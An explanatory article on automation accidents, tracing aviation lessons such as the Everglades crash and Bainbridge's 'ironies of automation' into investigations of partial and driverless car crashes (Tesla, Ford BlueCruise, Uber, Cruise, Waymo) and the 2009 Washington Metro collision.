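# Automation accidents outside aviation: road, rail, sea, industrial plants and health care

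## What an automation accident is, and what aviation learned from its own

An automation accident is one in which a machine was doing, or was expected to do, a task that a person once did, and the machine's behaviour or people's use of it contributed to the harm. The definition covers machines that steer, brake or deliver a drug, as well as those that only keep watch, such as collision warnings and bedside alarms, because people once did that too. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a NASA paper on airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry counted warning systems as automation for the same reason.

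These accidents fall into three kinds, which overlap a good deal. In some, the automation fails. Wiener and Curry describe a Swift Aire airliner, a twin-propeller Nord 262, that took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine. It was designed to detect a dead engine and turn that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A hydraulic hose in the device broke, and the device shut off the right propeller although the right engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still pulling, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

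In other accidents, the automation works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) recounts that the logic for distinguishing flight from ground did not detect the landing immediately, so the spoilers and thrust reversers that slow the aircraft deployed late. The A320 overran the runway, and two people died.

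Automation accidents can also happen when people misread or misuse a machine that is working. In 1992, an Air Inter crew approaching Strasbourg apparently set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft hit the ground. The two settings looked similar on the display. The distinction matters for prevention, because more reliable parts would not have prevented this crash.

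### Basic terms

Over-reliance, or complacency, means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. For example, a cook may stop looking into the oven because the timer has always rung. In a 1997 review of the field, the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse, and they called the neglect of helpful automation disuse. False alarms often cause disuse, as when someone takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer might overlook a wrong word, for instance, because the spelling checker did not underline it.

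A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to an input. With caps lock on, for example, pressing the "a" key types "A". Mode confusion is acting on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in, as people do when they keep retyping a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver shows it by seeing a cyclist glance back, realising that the cyclist wants to turn, and expecting to have to brake. A person who has lost this awareness because a machine has been doing the task is out of the loop. For example, a driver whose phone dies after an hour of spoken directions may not know which town comes next. Handover is the transfer of control from machine to person. It can be planned, as when a driver switches off cruise control before a village, or sudden, as when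 cruise control switches itself off on a hill.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. A thermostat has a higher degree of automation than a thermometer because it turns on the heating as well as measuring the temperature. The lumberjack effect is the much-debated claim that a higher degree of automation helps more in routine work but does more harm when the automation fails.

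### The Everglades crash

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied jet four months in service, was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked did not come on. *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), published by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the next eight minutes from the aircraft's recorders.

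The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed out over the unlit Everglades. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer pulled out the light fitting and jammed it while putting it back. The captain joined in and sent the second officer below the cockpit floor to look at the nose gear through an optical sight. At about that moment the aircraft dipped slightly and lost 100 feet, which nobody corrected for half a minute.

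The dip marked a change of autopilot mode. Pilots could override the autopilot's altitude-hold function by pushing or pulling the control wheel with a force of 15 pounds, or 20 on one of this aircraft's two autopilots. This released altitude hold but left the autopilot engaged in control wheel steering, a mode in which it steadied the aircraft's attitude and responded to light pressure on the wheel. The engagement lever did not move, and the only signs of the change were that a small light on the panel went out and "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays. The NTSB suggested that the captain had leaned on the wheel while turning to speak to the second officer. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the flight recordings do not prove it.

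Then one or both pilots reduced engine power, probably on purpose to correct the speed, and the aircraft began to sink. At 23:40:38, after it had lost 250 feet, a chime sounded for half a second, but nobody remarked on it. A flashing amber light should have accompanied the chime, but Eastern had disabled the light below 2,500 feet, according to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a page of lessons from the US aviation regulator. A controller in Miami saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display and asked how things were coming along. He didn't mention height, because the equipment sometimes gave false readings for a sweep or two. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the marsh, and 101 people were killed. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along, and both bulbs in the nose wheel's indicator light had burned out.

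The NTSB found that the autopilot stayed engaged, in a mode the crew did not know it was in, although later accounts, including Wiener and Curry's, often say it disengaged. The accident was therefore a case of mode confusion, not equipment failure. The board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments for the last four minutes. It also blamed over-reliance in general terms, citing testimony from pilots that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. The board found that Eastern's pilots had little feel for control wheel steering because the company taught the mode in training but forbade its use in service.

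Decades later, the FAA put more weight on the display and wrote that such a mode change should be "compelling and unmistakable". Both readings fit the evidence. The altimeters showed the descent throughout, so a pilot assigned to watch them would very likely have caught it. A loud, lasting warning might have alerted the crew even with nobody assigned. The FAA concedes that nobody can know whether the missing amber light would have been enough.

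### Bainbridge's argument

A decade after the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why lapses like this one are to be expected. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The most important of these are watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

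Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A deeper difficulty is that designers install the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right.

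Taking over requires skill and knowledge, and automation erodes both. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. People lose this fine timing when they stop using it, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. The operator also needs a current picture of the process. In plants run by hand, operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but a person who has to step in at once does not have that time. Something is usually already wrong when the operator takes over, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also worried about later generations of operators, who, unlike the first people to monitor automated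 plants, would not have learned to run them by hand.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. Like Wiener and Curry, she drew on a 1974 collection of papers about process operators, so the ideas later called "aviation lessons" did not all start in aviation.

The paper's argument rests on other people's findings, and some of its steps were weaker than others. Wiener and Curry had already pointed out that vigilance experiments mostly tested simple perception, such as spotting a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to remember and calculate. They left open whether attention fades in the same way during such tasks. They also knew of no accident in which investigators had cited the loss of flying skill.

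### How the airlines responded

None of this slowed the automation of cockpits. One reason was that airlines could save fuel. Wiener and Curry report an estimate that a 3 per cent saving could raise one large carrier's profits by 23 per cent. Airlines could also save labour. FlightGlobal notes that digital cockpits allowed them to fly wide-bodied aircraft without a flight engineer. Some automation also saved lives. After a TWA jet struck a Virginia mountain in 1974, Congress required airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground. Wiener and Curry credited it with a dramatic fall in such crashes, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

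The airlines did change how crews worked together. In 1972 the rest of the crew generally waited for the captain's orders, and on the Everglades flight nobody was explicitly assigned to fly the aircraft while the others dealt with the bulb. After a NASA workshop in 1979, United Airlines introduced crew resource management in 1981, which trains crews to divide up the work and to speak up when something looks wrong. Other airlines copied it, and the FAA eventually made it compulsory. Pilots and controllers could also report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

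Meanwhile, autopilots gained more modes. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of a China Airlines A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and then engaged the autopilot while still trying to land. They pushed the nose down as the autopilot trimmed it up, until the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 people and led the FAA to appoint a team of specialists, which published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Pilots described being surprised by the automation and asking questions such as "What is it doing now?" The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. It also noted that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, which can't be seen by studying crashes alone.

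The accident rate was the lowest it had ever been by 2013, but the old problems remained. That year the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, written by a joint working group of regulators and industry, listed weaknesses that included too much reliance on automated systems and continuing confusion about autopilot modes, as quoted in the companion volume of guidelines, Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019). In July 2013 an Asiana 777 crashed at San Francisco after the pilot flying unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control and the crew failed to monitor the airspeed. The accident resembled the Everglades crash of forty years earlier. The falling accident rate cannot show how much any one reform achieved, because the airlines changed their aircraft, warning systems and training over the same decades.

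### Six lessons, stated as claims

Six lessons come from this history. Support for them is uneven even within aviation, and they may not hold for drivers, ships' officers or nurses. Each leads to a prediction that evidence could contradict.

1. People monitor reliable automation poorly. The more dependable the machine, the fewer of its rare failures its watchers should catch. Wiener and Curry suspected a complication: middling reliability might be the most dangerous, because it wins trust that the machine does not merit. The claim is wrong if people watching a nearly faultless machine detect its failures as well as people watching a poor one.

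2. A machine must show its state and changes of state. Operators should make fewer mode errors when a change comes with a signal they cannot miss than when a small light goes out. Adding signals has a cost, however. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions and the 747 had 455, and by 1980 many in the industry thought that pilots had more than they could take in.

3. Sudden handovers fail. Someone who receives control without notice should do worse than someone who had it all along, and more notice should narrow the gap. In 1977 the researcher E. Edwards put this to designers as an open question. By 2019 Gawron was listing the sudden, unexpected takeover among the most serious problems that automation had brought.

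4. Unused skills fade. If so, manual performance declines with time since the last practice, and regular practice stops the decline. The early evidence was testimony from trainers, who saw it in first officers moving from highly automated jets to older ones. One airline doubled the en-route training it gave such pilots, and many crews took to switching off the autopilot to stay in practice. Loss of knowledge and skill was still a theme of the 2013 panel's report, published as *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*.

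5. Training about the automation and about one's own limits helps. People who have had it should misuse the same machine less often, and catch its failures sooner, than people who have not. Classroom teaching alone may not be enough: Eastern's pilots had learned about control wheel steering and then had no chance to use it.

6. Incident reporting and independent investigation prevent repeats. Warnings often come before the accident. Nord 262 propellers had shut themselves off before the Swift Aire crash. At Denver, a false stall warning led a Texas International crew to abandon a take-off and run off the end of the runway, and both pilots had met such false warnings before. An industry that collects these reports and acts on them should have fewer accidents of a kind it already knows about. Reports have blind spots, all the same. In figures that Gawron quotes from the 1996 review, wrong settings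 appeared in 28 per cent of reports and lack of mode awareness in only 6 per cent, perhaps because crews can hardly report what they never noticed.

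## Road investigations: drivers who stopped watching, and cars with no driver

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The standards body SAE International ranks it Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to notice whatever the system misses and take over at once.

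Bainbridge doubted that people could do this kind of job well, and in some ways it is harder on the road than in a cockpit. The Everglades crew had minutes to notice their mistake, whereas a driver may have five or ten seconds. Many drivers are also alone with the system, and nobody has tested them on it.

### Williston and the crashes that followed

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, drove under the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention by the turning force they put on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected such force for 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Even a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention, because the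 driver may be looking somewhere else.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and to stop their systems from working on roads they were not designed for. It then investigated three more Tesla crashes, in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. In each case, the board attributed the driver's inattention to over-reliance on the automation.

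Ford did not yet sell such a system, so it was not among the six companies. When it introduced BlueCruise, the design met both requests. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. The cars in the next two crashes therefore had the safeguards that the NTSB had wanted after Williston.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

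At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman in a Chevrolet came upon the Honda first and moved quickly into the next lane. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed before she looked in her mirror and saw another car hit it. The Ford struck the Honda at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

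The Ford's 44-year-old driver was heading home to Houston and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police, who found no sign that he had been drinking. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. That may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

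The second crash came eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. The driver of another Hyundai, a Genesis, swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. Then a Mach-E in hands-free mode ran into the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Again there was no braking or steering. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

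The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have added to the effect. Two seconds before impact, the car's camera photographed her holding a dark, phone-shaped object at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never got the phone, so they could not check whether she was using it for something else.

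Her speed also gave her less time to see the Elantra. Because of the curve in the road, it was in view for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds had she been driving at 45 mph. The Genesis may have hidden it for part of that time. The Ford stored only its last two seconds of traffic data, so nobody can tell for how long.

### Why the camera judged both drivers attentive

Ford's driver monitoring system points a camera at the driver's face from the top of the steering column. It sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwell, and counts only the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds straight, a warning appears on the dashboard, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the warnings grow more insistent, and eventually the car slows to a crawl or stops.

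The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects the driver facing the road, even for a fifth of a second. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he faced the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He was looking away for four of the five seconds, but no single look came near the limit, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. Any such timer has to restart at some point, but this one restarted too easily. Like Bainbridge's log-keepers, a driver can face the road without taking in a stopped car.

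In the Philadelphia crash, the weakness was the camera's position on the steering column, where it could see the driver's face but nothing between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. NTSB investigators put a stand-in driver in the same model, in the posture shown in the photograph, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Whether he held the phone upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. In the crash itself, it had recorded with high confidence that the driver watched the road for five unbroken seconds. Ford had not designed the system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

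Better driver-monitoring systems were possible. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, requires cars with its top rating to warn drivers after three seconds of looking away, or after glances away that add up to ten seconds within thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The car must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car built to these rules should have kept warning him.

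It is less clear that he would have heeded it. He had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. They did not escalate, so he presumably looked up each time, but he then went back to the screen. The NTSB regards monitoring as only one way to keep drivers engaged. It thinks a stronger approach is to design systems that keep the driver involved, for example by sharing the steering.

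### Why the car did not brake

One of two systems that might have slowed the Fords was the adaptive cruise control in BlueCruise. Both cars were traveling faster than 65 mph, and above that speed Ford had designed the system not to slow down for any vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford feared that braking suddenly for a false detection would endanger the traffic behind. Ford did not explain this limit in the owner's manual.

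The other was automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when a crash is imminent. It acts only when the combined camera and radar data reach level 5 on a confidence scale of 0 to 5. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but also picks up echoes from bridges and other fixed structures, so carmakers are reluctant to trigger hard braking on radar alone. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at confidence level 0, and the camera never detected a threat. A collision warning may have sounded in the last fifth of a second, far too late. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored such data recorded nothing about the crash.

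Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current system of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. Crash-test programmes had not required it, since American tests of emergency braking behind a stopped car ran at no more than 25 mph and Euro NCAP's at no more than about 50 mph. The board did not test the Mach-E at highway speed in the dark, so it concluded only that the crashes were "likely" beyond the system's abilities.

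From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid a stopped car altogether at up to 62 mph, and at least to switch on at up to 90 mph. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began to brake at the point where a car doing 62 mph would need to. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

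### How far automation was to blame

The NTSB named over-reliance in the probable cause of both crashes. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash, because that driver was apparently sober, had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked. But the board still inferred over-reliance from where he was looking, and people also stare at navigation screens when driving without automation.

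The drunk driver in Philadelphia was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and might well have hit the Elantra without any automation. The board never interviewed her. It wrote that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, but also that it could not determine how well she knew BlueCruise. The car's contribution to her speed is clearer. Ford fitted a feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and she evidently did. The feature also let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

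Drivers' accounts of what the car's automation was doing can be unreliable. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

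For the Ford crashes, investigators had recordings only because the company helped them. Without that help, they could not have told whether BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the second a month later from the NTSB.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its cameras detect repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to tighten the speed allowance. These requests cover only new vehicles. The board also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, to require better driver monitoring, recording of what the automation was doing, and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a crash.

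The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA has been slow to act on them. The board first asked for rules on data recording in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA later planned to propose some, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB called the inaction on recording "alarming". NHTSA also missed a November 2024 legal deadline for requiring technology that stops drunk drivers. It has researched driver monitoring but set no standard, while the European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

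### Tempe: when watching was the job

The Ford drivers were private motorists, but the woman behind the wheel in Tempe, Arizona, was at work, and her job was to monitor an experimental self-driving car. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. The NTSB's official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds as follows.

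| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Radar detects her; the car is doing about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks her up |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | The system does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | The system still expects her to stay out of the car's path |
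| 1.5 | An unknown object, not moving, partly in the lane | The system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, on a collision course | The steering plan no longer works; a one-second delay on hard braking begins |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | The delay ends; the car begins a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | A bicycle | The operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had tracked her for more than five seconds but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the board, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. The system also discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her,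 according to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking by a second so the system could check the danger first, because they worried about false alarms, as Ford's did. If even full braking could not prevent the crash by then, the car would only slow gently and alert the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving because, according to Streetsblog USA, the two were incompatible.

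The operator was therefore the last safeguard. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and looked up about a second before the impact. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed that she was not watching the road. Airlines had come to rely on a second person to catch such lapses. The unit had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan.

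The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The table supports a wider view of the causes, because either an attentive operator or software that kept track of a moving person could very likely have stopped the car.

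Uber rewrote the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one crash, which the engineers already knew in detail. The board asked NHTSA to make every company that tests such cars on public roads submit a safety assessment. In its reply the following March, NHTSA (2020) kept these assessments voluntary.

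### San Francisco: a driverless car and an incomplete account

By 2023 some companies had removed the human operator from their cars. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street there against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her.

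The taxi then moved off again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before it stopped. She survived with severe injuries. The second movement makes this an automation accident, since few human drivers could have avoided the first impact. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the software did so without having detected that a person was under the car, and nobody was inside to intervene.

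Cruise made matters worse by failing to tell the authorities clearly about the dragging. The day after the crash, its staff met officials, including some from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and tried to play them a video of the whole event. In some of the meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had meant to mislead them.

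Cruise's penalties were heavier than any that followed the Tempe crash. California suspended its permits three weeks after the Cruise crash. The company then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a collision. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports, and in a settlement with federal prosecutors it admitted submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Regulators can learn from a driverless crash only if the company hands over what its cars recorded, since there may be no driver to question.

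### Austin: school buses and a remote helper

The most important official inquiry into driverless cars since then concerns incidents that hurt nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights on and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, slowed to 5 mph for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove past while the arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report, according to its file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

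In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 such violations in the school year that had just begun. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* it filed with NHTSA, the company traced the fault to software versions released between August and early November.

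The problem continued after the update. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

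In this case the software had done the right thing and a person overruled it. The car was standing still and could have waited, so the agent did not face the kind of sudden handover at speed that worries pilots. But the agent, who was in another state, had to answer a question about the street that the car's own sensors had not resolved, and one word was enough to send the car on. The NTSB has not yet determined whether the agent was careless, had a poor view or misunderstood the question.

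Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision and said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning in Austin, which gives the claim some support. But one morning isn't enough to establish a rate, and a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it.

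Further incidents followed, including one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its inquiry. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the update was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). By then NHTSA was also examining a January collision in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school, and Waymo had recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive into freeway construction zones.

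The NTSB opened its school-bus case in January 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so an official explanation of the agent's answer is unlikely before 2027.

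## Rail investigations: when train detection or train control fails

Railways automated collision avoidance long before carmakers did, because a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Drivers rely on signals, which depend on equipment that detects where other trains are. If that equipment fails, the driver may see nothing wrong until it is too late to stop.

### How a railway detects its trains

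On many lines, the basic train detector is the track circuit. Engineers divide the track into electrically separate sections called blocks, which on the Washington Metro were between 39 and 1,565 feet long. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that a transmitter at one end of a block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. While the signal arrives, the receiver powers an electromagnetic switch, the track relay, and holds it up, which indicates that the block is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay then loses power and drops, and the block counts as occupied.

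With this arrangement, most faults stop trains unnecessarily. If a wire breaks or the transmitter fails, the relay drops as it would for a train. Engineers call a system fail-safe if the failure of a component does not put it into an unsafe state. They call a failure that does so a wrong-side failure. A track circuit responds safely to a missing signal, but it cannot reject a stray signal that closely resembles the real one.

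Automatic train control uses these detections to keep trains apart. In Washington, equipment beside the track calculated a safe speed for each train based on which blocks ahead were occupied, and sent it to the train as a command through the rails. In automatic mode, the train accelerated and braked to match these commands while an operator in the front cab watched. In manual mode, the operator drove, but the train still braked automatically if it exceeded the commanded speed. As another fail-safe, a train that received no command stopped.

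Two features of the equipment mattered in 2009. It sent commands only into blocks that registered as occupied, and it calculated those commands from the current state of the track, without using any record of where the trains had been a moment earlier.

### Fort Totten: the train that vanished

On 17 June 2009, a Metro crew replaced one of the parts that connect the track circuit to the rails, in a 738-foot block north of Fort Totten station. To make the circuit work with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, which was within its permitted range. But the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. At the new setting, these pulses were strong enough that the receiver responded as if the signal had come through the rails. The relay therefore stayed up, indicating that the block was empty,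 even when a train was in it.

For the next five days, almost every train disappeared from the control system as it crossed this block. Each one lost its speed command and began to slow, but its momentum carried it into the next block, where the equipment detected it again. No operator is known to have reported the problem, which did not stand out because trains often lost the speed command briefly in heavy traffic.

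On the afternoon of 22 June, the operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against the rules, because he liked to pull further into stations than the automatic system did, to be sure that every door was at the platform. He was catching up with another train and entered the block at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When the fail-safe rule cut his speed command to zero, the train stopped entirely within the faulty block, where the equipment could not detect it. He assumed that he was waiting for the train ahead.

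Train 112 was following train 214 in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m., while the equipment could still detect train 214, train 112 received a command to stop, and it stopped about 20 seconds later. The operator told her passengers that there was a train ahead. At 4:57:20 the speed command returned to 55 mph, and her train accelerated automatically. The collision cut the power to the track at about 4:58:08. It killed the operator and eight other people, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

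A curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train, train 214. Investigators repeated the approach with similar trains and found that part of train 214 would have come into view at about 1,180 feet, and all of its rear at 470 feet. At 55 mph, a train covers 470 feet in less than six seconds. If the operator had hit the emergency brake as soon as she had a full view, her train would still have struck the other at about 24 mph. With a three-second delay, it would have struck at 44 mph. She did press the brake, but the damage suggests an impact at about 49 mph.

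The NTSB concluded that the operator did not have enough time to stop once the stopped train was in full view. Its figures imply that a train needs about 580 feet to stop from 55 mph, so she could have prevented the collision by braking within about seven seconds of the first partial view. But she would first have had to judge that the train round the bend was on her track, that it was standing still, and that her own train was not about to brake by itself, as it had presumably done many times before. The board cited research on over-reliance, which may have delayed her by a few seconds, but even a wary operator would have had very little time to spare.

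Operators had prevented collisions once before, in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. Both times, the train behind was in automatic mode, and its operator saw the danger and braked. One stopped about 50 feet short of the train ahead, and the other about 20 feet short.

### How Metro lost the warnings

Metro's engineers learned from the Rosslyn incident that a circuit could detect trains near its ends and miss them in the middle. They told technicians to test the middle of each block too, by laying a conductor across the rails to imitate an axle. They also wrote software that searched past records for trains that had gone undetected. Aviation's incident reporting is meant to produce this kind of response, but Metro's did not last. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew of the new test procedure. Metro could find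 no record that anyone had run the software every month, as the engineers had advised.

The crew leader at Fort Totten said she had tested the circuit in three places, by her own choice, and it had passed. When investigators tested it after the crash, it failed in the middle. The circuit was so erratic on the morning of her test that the recorded data can neither confirm nor refute her account. The NTSB thought the full test would have exposed the fault, and it named Metro's failure to adopt the test across the system as part of the probable cause.

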